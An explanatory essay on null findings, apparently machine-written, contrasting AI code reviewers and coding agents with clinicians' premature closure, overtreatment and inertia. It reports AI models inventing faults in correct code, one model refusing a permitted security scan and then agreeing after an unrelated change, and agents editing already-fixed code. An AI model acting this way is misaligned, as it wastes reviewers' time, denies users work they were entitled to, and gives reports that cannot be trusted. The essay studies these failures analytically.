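# Teaching AI systems when the right answer is that nothing is wrong

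## What a null finding is and why it is hard to give

A null finding is a report that someone searched for a fault and found none. A doctor gives one when a scan is clear, and an auditor gives one when the accounts add up. People now ask AI systems for the same kind of judgement about software, medical images and risks, and very often nothing is wrong. Teaching a system to answer truthfully in those cases is a separate task from teaching it to find faults, and deciding whether to believe the answer is another.

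*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) reviewed a short function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 35 and 21, the function called itself with 14 and 21 over and over, without end. The model pointed this out and reordered the arguments, and the repaired function correctly returned 7. Someone could then give the repaired function to a new reviewer, human or model, and ask what is wrong with it.

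Nothing is. But the question takes a fault for granted, and the reviewer can reply in four ways that people tend to run together.

### Four answers to one question

The reviewer might report a fault anyway, for instance that the function mishandles negative numbers, when nobody asked it to handle them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted some 4,200 explanations that five models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In nearly half, the model asserted faulty logic in broad terms, often with no input that would expose it. In another 14% it held the program to a requirement that the task never stated. (Those models are old by now, and Farrag later showed that some of the "correct" programs were defective, so a portion of the complaints must have been fair.)

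Or the reviewer might trace the code by hand from 35 and 21 down to 7, try a zero, run the tests, and report that none of these checks turned up a fault. That report is a null finding, a claim about the code that can be false.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot say whether a program is correct because the requirement contradicts itself. One benchmark task that Farrag examined asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input, then gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5, even though 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The honest reply is "I cannot tell". Declining to answer because the information does not allow it is called abstention, and it is different from saying that the code is sound.

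A reviewer may also decline for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, on more than fifty of its code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model refused to look for security flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. The code was the same both times, so a reader can learn nothing about it from the refusal.

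A null finding, an abstention, a refusal and a search that never happened can all reach the reader as an empty list of findings. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that read and edit software on their own) reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone. The researchers scored any empty set of edits as a correct "abstention", though they wanted agents to leave the code alone because of a null finding. The two models they tried left the code alone even more often when the existing fix was partial or wrong than when it was good. The models' inaction on the sound code was therefore weak evidence that they knew it was sound.

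### What stands behind "I found nothing"

A report of a fault can include an example that proves it. Anyone who doubts that the function is broken can run it on 35 and 21 and see it fail. No single example can prove a null finding. The only evidence for it is the search, so the reader has to ask whether that search would have found a fault if there had been one.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, made this point about clinical trials. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators reported that they needed 1,800 patients but had only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of reaching a statistically significant result if the difference that mattered to doctors really existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure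 rates.

The label "correct" on a benchmark program is also a null finding, and it has to be backed by a search for bugs. Farrag found that the code Jin and Chen released for checking one set of their programs defined tests for each program but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore passed without any search for bugs, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. Once Farrag made the tests run, no buggy program passed, and 26 of those labelled correct failed. Counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's own stricter audit.

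A serious search can still miss things. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer software curl, published extracts from an AI-written security report in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos had used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", described the method and listed the areas covered. Seven weeks after Stenberg received it, the project disclosed two memory-safety faults, in curl's *UAF after pause in socket callback* (2026) and curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). (UAF, or use-after-free, means that a program keeps using memory it has already given back.) The callback fault affected every release from 8.13.0 to 8.20.0, so the scanned code very probably contained it, and HTTP/2 was on the report's list of covered areas. The null finding was therefore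 probably false. It was still more useful than a bare "looks fine", because outsiders could compare the stated method and coverage with the faults found later.

The same report also contained false positives. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team upheld one, classified one as an ordinary bug, and rejected three because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

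### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a report of a fault where there is none, and a false null is a null finding given where a fault was present. We can calculate how many of each to expect, and the results surprise most people the first time.

Suppose a check covers 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty. The prevalence, or proportion of items that are faulty, is 5%. The check flags 90% of the faulty items (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity).

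| | Faulty items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check reports a fault | 45 | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| Check reports no fault | 5 (false nulls) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 45 are right, or 32%. Of the 860 null findings, 855 are right, or more than 99%. Most alarms from this fairly good check are false because sound items outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one. Wrongly flagging 10% of the sound items therefore produces more alarms than catching 90% of the faulty ones. Doctors also overlook this. In *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, a page of the Merck Manual, Mandell counts it as a reasoning error to forget that positive results for a rare disease are more likely to be false than true.

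A rubber stamp that marks everything "fine" would be right on 950 items in 1,000, compared with the real check's 900, but it would find none of the 50 faults. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad score for this kind of work. The share of null findings that are correct isn't much better by itself, because the stamp gets 95% there too. The measure that matters is how much a null finding lowers the chance that an item is faulty. For an item picked at random, that chance is 1 in 20. It falls to 5 in 860, or about 1 in 170, once the real check has passed the item, but stays at 1 in 20 after the stamp.

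The 32% and the 99% both depend on the prevalence as well as on the check. At a prevalence of 30%, the same check would be right in 79% of its alarms and about 95% of its null findings. Farrag did this calculation for six current models that had to explain and fix whatever they rejected, using error rates measured after correcting the labels. About 35% of the rejections are of correct code if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, compared with about 12% if 30 are.

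When faults are rare, the gains come from raising specificity. Raising it from 90% to 99% in the example cuts the false alarms from 95 to about 10, so that 83% of alarms are right. Alarms from present-day AI can be mostly correct. By October 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, was calling the AI-assisted vulnerability reports that reach curl "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. Somebody still has to check each report, and many can arrive at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a single email from an Anthropic scanning service with 45 claimed vulnerabilities in it. Models also miss faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that every reviewer setting they tried accepted at least 45% of wrong patches, though some of their tests may have demanded more than the task did.

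The terms in this literature are easy to misread. In medicine, a "false negative" is a missed disease. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected, which is a false alarm. Shen and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. In the example above, that rate is 10%, while the share of alarms that are false is 68%.

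### Stopping too soon, and doing too much

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before doing enough to support it. The conclusion may be a fault or the absence of one.

Mandell ranks stopping too early among the most common diagnostic errors and gives the example of a woman with a long history of migraine who arrives with a severe headache. The doctor diagnoses another migraine, but she has a new bleed around the brain. The diagnosis is wrong, and it is also a false all-clear because it implies that nothing dangerous is happening. A code reviewer can stop too early and either report a false problem or miss a real one. One reviewer sees an odd-looking comparison and declares a boundary error without testing the boundary. Another sees the tests pass and approves the code without checking what they test. Telling these reviewers to be stricter or more lenient would only change which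 mistake they make.

Action bias is the tendency to do or report something when leaving things alone would be right. Agents can show it even after a thorough search. Gloaguen and colleagues found that some agents worked out that a bug was already fixed and then edited the code anyway.

Cloudflare describes a similar tendency in models that look for bugs, which report some "whether the code has any or not". This is an impression from long use, and Cloudflare gives no count. It also says it deliberately tunes its own system to over-report so that it misses fewer bugs. Over-reporting is reasonable for exploration, but it takes a lot of time when a person has to read and dismiss every speculative finding.

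This habit may partly come from how developers train models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into more text. Developers first adjust those numbers on a vast body of writing until the model is good at predicting what comes next, and then on examples of good answers to requests. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks. A set of tests, a human rater or another model gives each attempt a score, known as the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This strengthens whatever behaviour the tasks reward, whether or not anyone intended it. If every task contains a bug to fix, the model can get a high score only by changing the code.

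Gloaguen and colleagues suspect this, since tasks that require a change dominate the reinforcement learning of coding models. They did not test the idea by training a model on a different mix of tasks, but one of their results is consistent with it. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it did not help, and made one model worse, unless they were also told they could leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix.

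## How clinicians stop too early and do too much

Medicine has documented both mistakes for much longer than computing has. Doctors have counted how often their colleagues stopped looking too soon, and in one famous study, doctors repeatedly recommended surgery for children whom another doctor had just judged healthy. The evidence is uneven, and some popular explanations of it have very little support.

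### Settling on the first diagnosis

Medical researchers were writing about premature closure by the mid-1980s. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) found that premature closure occurred often when they gave physicians, residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) and medical students three written cases and asked for a complete and precise list of each patient's problems.

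Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, then looked for this error in the records of real patients. They audited 35 records with a computer-based set of rules and judged the diagnostic conclusion unjustified in 24, though an unjustified conclusion can still be right. Doctors at every level of training made the error, and other doctors accepted it without question. Mandell describes how this happens today. One doctor enters a diagnosis as probable, later electronic notes repeat it, and eventually everyone treats it as established. A second opinion is worth much less when the second doctor starts from the first one's conclusion.

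*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is the best-known count of the causes of diagnostic error. The researchers collected 100 errors by specialists in adult medicine, using autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed the factors that contributed to each error. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93 they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Problems in the system around the doctor, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of cases, and errors of thinking contributed to 74%. The most common single cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, while lack of knowledge was uncommon.

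These figures can't measure how risky it is to stop early, because every case in the collection was an error. Doctors also stop early with many patients whose first diagnosis is correct, and a study of errors leaves those cases out.

Reviewers who know how a case ended also tend to see a mistake in it. An article on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, discusses a 62-year-old woman who came to hospital with crushing chest pain. Her doctors treated her for a possible heart attack, and she later died of a tear in the aorta. A commentator had classed this as a diagnostic error. The article argues that it wasn't one, and recommends that independent panels judge the process of care and not its outcome.

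Premature closure is common in most newer counts, but its rank varies. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (2022), doctors looking back on their own errors named it among the three most common biases. It was also among the three most common causes in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023). But *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room* (2022), also from Japan, found relatively few cases of premature closure and a lot of overconfidence.

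Some of this disagreement is probably about labels. The survey of Japanese doctors explained "anchoring", another item on its list, as clinging to a first thought and not considering other possibilities. Graber's definition of premature closure is very close to this, so the same mistake could be counted as either.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality on an image makes a person more likely to miss another, an effect they call satisfaction of search. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), reports that it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) added simulated nodules (small round spots) to chest X-rays and found that readers became less accurate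 on the abnormalities that were already there.

The abnormalities that people miss in this way are not especially hard to see. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers find them fairly reliably when nothing else is wrong with the image. The paper also describes a particularly bad case, in which the first finding is a false alarm and the reader then misses a cancer. A reader who raises many false alarms may therefore also miss more real disease.

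The name suggests that the reader feels satisfied and stops. For a long time the evidence for this was poor. When researchers first timed radiologists, the radiologists spent as long on X-rays with an extra nodule as on those without. But a later experiment used CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. Readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and about 12 seconds less on all the others combined, so they searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly even though they took about as long overall.

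Adamo and colleagues also review evidence for other explanations. People miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears from the screen once they have found it, which suggests that keeping the first target in mind uses up attention. They also miss fewer when the two targets are alike, perhaps because finding one prepares them to notice similar ones.

Hollingworth and colleagues revisited the early-stopping explanation with a task called Ghosts in the Forest. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense woodland. Each of the 36 scenes had three versions, identical except that one contained an easy face, one a faint face and one both. Sixty members of the public saw each scene once and had about 30 seconds to search it. They missed the faint face more often when the easy one was also present, and so did a smaller group of working radiologists. The effect was largest in the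 people who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face.

The researchers conclude that stopping early is a substantial cause of the misses. The versions matched so closely that the easy face almost certainly caused people to miss the faint one. But the link between stopping time and misses is only a correlation across people, because the experiment did not make anyone search for longer.

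Radiologists may also be making a different mistake now. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, by Berbaum and Krupinski, repeated the chest X-ray experiment. The added nodules no longer made readers less accurate at detecting other abnormalities, but they did make readers more reluctant to report those abnormalities, even though the readers searched for just as long. More searching helps a reader who didn't look at part of the image, but not one who saw a shadow and decided not to mention it, because that reader's threshold for reporting is too high.

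### The tonsil study

The classic evidence that doctors do too much comes from New York in the 1930s. Doctors at the time recommended removing children's tonsils for coughs, arthritis, general weakness and much else, partly because they believed infected tonsils spread disease through the body, as *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* recounts. *Event and Comment* reproduces an early survey of three schools in which doctors put only 4% to 12.5% of pupils in the category "requiring no operation".

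The American Child Health Association studied 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York and found that 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and advised surgery for nearly half. The association then sent the children judged not to need surgery to different doctors, who did not know about the earlier verdicts, and repeated the process with those whom the second group of doctors also judged not to need it. Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen* ("medical art" or evidence-based decisions) gives the figures for each round.

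| Examination | Children examined | Surgery advised | Share | Passed as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% | 215 |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% | 116 |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% | 65 |

The study stopped there, with 65 children out of the original 1,000 who still had their tonsils and whom no doctor wanted to operate on.

Harry Bakwin, a paediatrician at New York University, retold the study in a 1945 article in the New England Journal of Medicine to demonstrate "the absurdity of indiscriminate tonsillectomy". According to Time, he blamed the operation for many cases of pneumonia and polio, and for 80 deaths a year from overdoses of anaesthetic. He also thought that doctors were too ready to regard large tonsils, flat feet and heart murmurs as serious ailments when they were often normal variations.

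If the doctors had been identifying the children who needed surgery, the second set of doctors should have found far fewer of them, because the first set had already picked out most of them. Instead, each set recommended surgery for about 45% of the children they examined. If every doctor had ignored the child and drawn lots with a 45% chance of recommending surgery, about 65 of the 389 children (389 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55) would have gone through all three rounds without a recommendation for surgery.

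So the verdicts were extremely unreliable, but it is much less clear whether the doctors were also biased towards surgery. Nobody established which children really needed the operation, so the false alarms can't be counted. And the association re-examined only the children whom doctors had passed. Repeating that kind of check will leave very few children passed, whatever their true condition. If the association had sent back the 174 children recommended for surgery in the first round, new doctors might well have passed more than half of them, and people would have remembered the study as one about inconsistency. The doctors may also have been picking out the worse half of whichever group they saw.

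Whether children had their tonsils removed continued to depend heavily on who made the decision. The health researcher John Wennberg found that a Vermont child's chance of losing their tonsils ranged from 8% to nearly 70% across local hospital markets, according to The New York Review of Books. Children's medical needs presumably don't vary that much within one small state, but we can't tell from these figures which places had the right rate.

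In *Do physicians have a bias toward action?*, Ayanian and Berwick (1991) retested the tonsil finding on modern paediatricians with a better design. They wrote case descriptions for three decisions: whether to put drainage tubes in a child's eardrums, whether to order an X-ray and whether to send the child to the emergency room. One group of paediatricians rated how likely they would be to act in each case. Other paediatricians then judged the cases with the highest and lowest ratings.

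Where the original group had been least likely to act, the new doctors were more inclined to put in tubes (p = 0.004, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups behaved alike). They also leaned towards ordering more X-rays, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.076). Where the original group had been most likely to act, the new doctors were about as inclined to act.

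If doctors were merely inconsistent, those giving new opinions should recommend more action where the original group wanted little and less where it wanted a lot. The experiment found only the shift towards more action. This makes it better evidence of action bias than the tonsil study, although it used written cases rather than real patients and the effect apparently did not extend to emergency referrals.

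### Why doctors might lean towards action

One common explanation is that doctors get more blame for missing a disease than for diagnosing one that isn't there. Scheff (1963), in *Decision rules, types of error, and their consequences in medical diagnosis*, traced this to a moral rule in medicine that calling a sick person well is worse than calling a well person sick. Criminal courts lean the other way, since they would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

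Lawsuits also seem to support this. *Why Do Doctors Make Diagnosis Errors?* (Marcus, 2017) cites a study by The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, of 1,180 claims against specialists in adult medicine. In 39% of them, the main allegation was a late or missed diagnosis. But patients can only sue over what they know about, and someone who had an unnecessary scan rarely learns that it was unnecessary. The figure also can't show that fear of being sued changes what doctors do.

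Blame may instead push clinicians toward inaction. In *When Doing Nothing Feels Safer*, a review of psychiatric treatment, De las Cuevas (2026) observes that people can easily connect harm to a decision when a patient reacts badly to a new drug, but find it harder to say where the doctor went wrong when a patient simply stays ill on the old one. Psychologists call it "omission bias" when people prefer harm from inaction to similar harm from action. De las Cuevas accepts that doctors can also have the opposite bias, and says nobody has adequately measured how much omission bias affects psychiatric treatment.

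Perhaps people blame doctors for whichever harm is easier to trace. A missed cancer usually shows up eventually, so doctors have reason to fear missing something when they make a diagnosis. When they prescribe a drug, they have reason to fear acting, because a bad reaction may appear within days.

Patients' expectations may also push doctors to act. Someone who has waited weeks for an appointment can be disappointed to hear "it's nothing", and a prescription lets the doctor end the conversation politely. But the paediatricians in Ayanian and Berwick's experiment still leaned towards action when they judged cases on paper, with no worried parent in the room and no risk of being sued. Expectations and lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, unless the doctors were following habits from the clinic.

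Tests also lead to more tests. If a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, a healthy person who takes ten such tests has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Doctors then order another test to check each alarm, and that test can raise a false alarm too. A doctor who orders a test just to make sure can end up ordering a biopsy, even though each step looked sensible.

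Clinicians also lack feedback on whether they made the right decision. A doctor who correctly leaves a patient alone usually hears nothing more, but the same is true when the patient gets worse and goes to somebody else. A surgeon who removes healthy tonsils sees a child who recovers well and has no tonsil trouble afterwards, so the mistake looks like a success. This argument is based on how clinics work, and it would take an experiment to show how much the lack of feedback matters.

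### When doing nothing is the mistake

Doctors also fail to act when they should. Phillips and colleagues named this "clinical inertia" in 2001 and defined it as "recognition of the problem, but failure to act". *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care* (Lebeau, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2014) describes how serious it can be with high blood pressure. Treatment can cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease by up to 30%, yet in most European countries about half of the people with a diagnosis get no treatment, and half of those treated don't reach their target. Patients and health systems account for some of this. There is also a diagnostic version, a false null in which staff record a high reading in someone with no history of the condition and still label the patient normal.

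It is hard to tell how common inertia is, because an unchanged prescription looks the same whether the doctor forgot about it or chose to leave it alone. Lebeau and colleagues reviewed 89 articles on inertia and found contradictory claims, most with little or no supporting data. They recommend distinguishing appropriate inaction from inappropriate inertia. Phillips had recognized the difficulty from the start and warned that applying guidelines uniformly could lead to overtreatment.

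Aujoulat, Jacquemin and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical inertia in general practice, a matter of debate*, discussed clinical inertia with 114 Belgian general practitioners in eight groups. Many of the doctors disliked the term, and some found it insulting. They agreed that they often departed from guidelines, but said they usually had reasons, such as the patient's wishes or the number of drugs the patient was already taking. One doctor described leaving alone a 75-year-old woman with somewhat raised blood pressure and blood sugar, who was happy with her life and enjoyed a small piece of cake every day.

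They also complained of a double bind. If they prescribed everything in the guidelines, the health system might blame them for overspending.

The doctors did admit to real inertia, which happened when they felt overwhelmed or powerless and had little to do with careful reasoning. One said that after thirty or so patients it was easy to put off dealing with a borderline reading until next time. Another skipped a prescription because the form was at the bottom of the pile. The inertia they recognised in their own work was more often failing to investigate in time than failing to prescribe more.

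The doctors judged their own conduct in front of colleagues, and nobody checked their accounts against records or followed up the patients. The study is good evidence that doctors often have reasons for not acting, but much weaker evidence that those reasons are good.

Aujoulat and colleagues take a stricter test from earlier work by Reach. Under this test, inaction is inertia only if a recommendation exists and the doctor knows it, believes that it applies to this patient and has the means to follow it, but still doesn't. De las Cuevas adds a test for good inaction, which should be reasoned, proportionate and limited in time, with stated criteria for looking again. "Come back in six weeks, and we'll treat it if it is still above this level" passes that test, but "Let's leave it for now" doesn't because it sets no time limit or criteria.

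### Why pushing the other way doesn't work

Simply telling doctors to do more to correct inertia, or less to correct overtreatment, may cause new problems. De las Cuevas warns that attempts to correct inertia could lead doctors to escalate treatment needlessly, prescribe too many drugs at once, or stop a treatment too soon.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* bases the choice to test or treat on two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

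In the simplest version, the doctor chooses between treating and not treating, with no option to test. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, B the benefit of treating an ill patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. Most patients just above that threshold are healthy, so even a doctor who follows the best possible policy will treat some healthy people.

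Telling a doctor to be bolder or more cautious changes the threshold for diagnosing a problem but doesn't improve the evidence. The earlier check of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, produced 95 false alarms and 5 false nulls. Suppose a push to miss less raises sensitivity from 90% to 98% but lowers specificity from 90% to 70%. False nulls fall to 1, but false alarms rise to 285. If a push for restraint instead raises specificity to 99% but lowers sensitivity to 60%, false alarms fall to about 10 and false nulls rise to 20.

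Either change might be worth making if the old threshold was wrong, but neither makes the doctor better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. That takes better evidence, such as a careful look at the rest of the scan or a second opinion from someone who hasn't read the first.

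## How experienced clinicians learn to hold back

Doctors often have to decide what to do before better evidence is available. New doctors tend to find this very hard. Doctors seem to get better at it with experience, but most of the research consists of interviews with experienced doctors, and hardly any of it tracks what happened to the patients they left alone.

### Certainty and comfort

In *Comfort with uncertainty*, Ilgen, Eva and colleagues (2019) distinguish certainty, which is a clinician's confidence in their reading of the case, from comfort, which is their confidence that they can act safely or watch and wait safely. A clinician can have either without the other, so experienced doctors who hold back are not necessarily surer of the diagnosis.

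A doctor who concludes that a child's ear infection will clear up without antibiotics, and happily sends the child home, is both certain and comfortable.

It is more awkward when a doctor is certain of the diagnosis but still uncomfortable. In *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’*, Belhomme, Lescoat and colleagues (2026) interviewed young doctors, one of whom had a patient who clearly had cancer of the oesophagus and couldn't eat. The doctor didn't know how to manage this. After trying to pass a feeding tube on a Friday evening, failing and hurting the patient, the doctor promised an operation without knowing whether the patient could safely have an anaesthetic.

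Another doctor in that study was uncertain and uncomfortable. At the end of a shift without sleep, the doctor could not find a patient's pulse or measure his blood pressure, and was too tired and stressed to think of feeling for the pulse by hand.

Ilgen and colleagues give an example of comfort without certainty, in which an emergency physician treats a patient who is struggling to breathe. The cause could be heart failure, pneumonia or another lung problem. The physician doesn't know which, but knows what to do: monitor the oxygen level, bring the equipment for a breathing tube to the bedside, and try a drug that clears excess fluid. If the patient improves, heart failure becomes more likely. If not, the dose has probably done no lasting harm, and the physician considers other causes.

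Restraint usually depends on this last combination, because doctors can rarely be certain that nothing is wrong. Only an expensive or risky test could exclude some rare disease in nearly every case. A doctor who needs to be certain before stopping will either keep ordering tests, each of which could raise a false alarm, or seize on a diagnosis to end the doubt. According to Ilgen and colleagues, skilled clinicians choose not to pursue the rare possibilities but stay alert for changes that would make them more likely.

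That alertness is essential. In the doctoral thesis *Comfort with uncertainty in medical professionals*, which reprints the review, Ilgen (2021) likens comfort without vigilance to premature closure. The feeling of comfort can also mislead. People who find a text easy to read tend to conclude that they have learned it, and Ilgen suspects that clinicians likewise judge their grasp of a case by how smoothly it is going.

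Most researchers use the term "tolerance of uncertainty" for the ability to keep working well while a question is open, without forcing an answer. Ilgen prefers "comfort" because researchers have often treated tolerance as a fixed trait, whereas the same doctor can be comfortable with a feverish toddler and lost with a rare heart defect. The distinction is useful theory, but it comes from a synthesis of other people's work, and Ilgen concedes that we can't tell from the literature how common this kind of comfort is or how much risk it carries.

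### From hasty to patient

For *Exploring adaptive expertise in residency* (2023), Gamborg, Mylopoulos and colleagues spent 80 hours watching 27 new doctors treat 32 older patients in two Danish emergency departments. The doctors had been in the job for about six weeks on average. They believed others expected them to perform as well as their experienced colleagues, which made uncertainty harder for them to tolerate. A doctor in that position has a good reason not to say "I don't know yet", which may sound like incompetence.

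Belhomme and colleagues studied how residents' responses to uncertainty change during training. In interviews averaging 45 minutes, they asked 14 residents from nine specialties at Rennes University Hospital in France to recall a situation in which they had felt particularly uncertain. One remembered wanting to solve every problem immediately at the very beginning of residency, but now reviews the patient's file first to see what has already happened and what colleagues have tried. Another remembered not wanting to see patients at all when unsure, and arranging for a senior doctor to go instead.

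The more experienced residents also seemed better at judging what could wait. One Friday, a resident decided to leave a patient's admission to hospital until the following week. The patient was in no physical danger for the next two days, no beds were free, and the difficult decisions about his cancer needed a lot of discussion anyway. The resident knew that the weekend would be hard on the family.

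The resident who had learned to take time admitted that they still always looked for a solution, even a poor one. They sometimes settled on an answer too early (premature closure) and got stuck in "tunnel vision" because having an answer was reassuring.

Belhomme and colleagues interviewed each resident once, so the evidence of change over time comes largely from residents' memories. The researchers also did not judge whether anyone's response was right. Final-year residents in France have more authority than beginners, so some of them may have become more patient partly because they were allowed to wait.

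### Two studies of doctors who would rather not treat

For *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* (2015), Islam, Weir and colleagues used the critical decision method to interview ten infectious-disease specialists in Salt Lake City, who averaged 18.5 years of experience. Each specialist described one real, difficult case from start to finish. The interviewer then worked out a timeline, went back over each decision in detail, and asked what the specialist would have done if the facts had been different.

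Watchful waiting in place of antibiotics was one of the five strategies that emerged. One specialist judged that a patient needed nothing that day, but said that if the risk of an infected heart valve had looked high, the team would have taken three blood cultures and then started antibiotics.

The specialists found waiting hard to defend. One explained that prescribing an antibiotic feels like doing something, even when it is inappropriate. If the patient then develops *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, people regard it as an unlucky complication, but when a doctor holds back and the infection returns, they ask why the doctor did nothing. The psychiatrists whom De las Cuevas described face the opposite pressure, so the direction of the pressure may depend largely on which harms a specialty has come to accept as normal.

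These specialists were also willing to treat. One was considering lifelong antibiotics for a man who had nearly died twice from similar infections with the same organism. The man tolerated the drug well, and another relapse could be disastrous. The specialists all compared the consequences of treating needlessly with those of wrongly waiting, and the comparison favoured waiting only in some cases. The study relies on their memories of cases they chose themselves, so it can't show how often they waited or whether waiting was correct.

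McMahon, Spooner and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Paediatricians Manage Comfort with Uncertainty in Clinical Decision-Making*, showed 34 paediatricians in Ireland a video of a consultation about a well five-year-old girl with a soft heart murmur and no warning signs, then interviewed each of them. The paediatricians had a median of 12 years' experience as consultants. Almost all would have told the family that the murmur was innocent and needed no follow-up.

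Most of them added that they would not always do this in practice, because some parents are too anxious to accept it. In the written scenario, the girl's mother insists on a heart scan, so the paediatrician refers them to a cardiologist, and they join a two-year waiting list. By then both mother and daughter are convinced that she has a heart problem, because they can see no other reason for the referral.

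The paediatricians were both certain and comfortable in this case, but that wasn't always enough for them to hold back, since a correct finding that nothing is wrong also has to satisfy someone else. The study is less informative about restraint in doubtful cases, because the researchers chose a case with clear, reassuring findings. McMahon, who conducted every interview, also works in a paediatric cardiology department, so some paediatricians may have been reluctant to admit how readily they refer children with harmless murmurs to cardiologists.

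### What experienced doctors do while they wait

Experienced doctors first recognise what kind of situation they are in, which they may be able to do long before they have a diagnosis. The paediatricians mentally checked that the girl was keeping up with other children, that she was never breathless, that her pulses were good, and that the murmur faded when she sat up. These signs reassure only someone who knows what healthy children are like. *Experiences of the Management of Uncertainty Amongst Musculoskeletal First Contact Practitioners* is an interview study of clinicians who are the first to see patients with muscle and joint problems. One of them worried that junior colleagues would struggle to spot the abnormal because they hadn't yet "seen a lot of normal".

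In *Clinical Reasoning*, Donroe, Egger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 doctors with outstanding reputations, all but one at Yale New Haven Hospital. These doctors accepted that a complex case would be confusing at first, then separated the findings that fitted together from those that didn't. If something still didn't fit, they returned to the patient, because they suspected they had missed part of the history. They also valued a willingness to doubt their own diagnoses. The study had no comparison group of ordinary doctors, who might have said much the same.

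Experts also plan for the case going wrong. Ilgen and colleagues recommend that supervisors ask trainees "what will we do if X happens?" before it does. An emergency physician may bring breathing equipment to the bedside and never use it, but having it there makes it safer to hold off. A doctor who foresees a likely problem that neither they nor the hospital could handle has a reason to get help now.

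Clinicians often get help from colleagues. The infectious-disease specialists discussed hard cases at a weekly conference and emailed former mentors, and Ilgen's thesis describes clinicians "borrowing comfort" from colleagues when a problem is at the edge of their abilities. But consultation can also encourage action. One of the Rennes residents had a patient whose doctors suspected that her lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, had returned. Repeated biopsies failed to prove it, but the team met and approved a trial treatment anyway. The resident doubted that any of the doctors would have made that decision alone. Members of a group share responsibility for its decision, which can make it easier either to wait or to treat.

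Experienced clinicians also know when to slow down. Much of their work is close to automatic, and the skill lies in noticing when it shouldn't be. In *Warning bells*, Ilgen, Teunissen and colleagues (2021) found that discomfort served as the signal. When a case developed unexpectedly, or part of it was beyond the clinicians' abilities, their unease prompted them to watch more closely, proceed more deliberately and think about whom to call. An emergency paediatrician in McMahon's study described phoning a colleague about cases that had no definite warning sign but still didn't "sit well". Regular case conferences serve a similar purpose, and because they are scheduled, they don't depend on anyone feeling uneasy.

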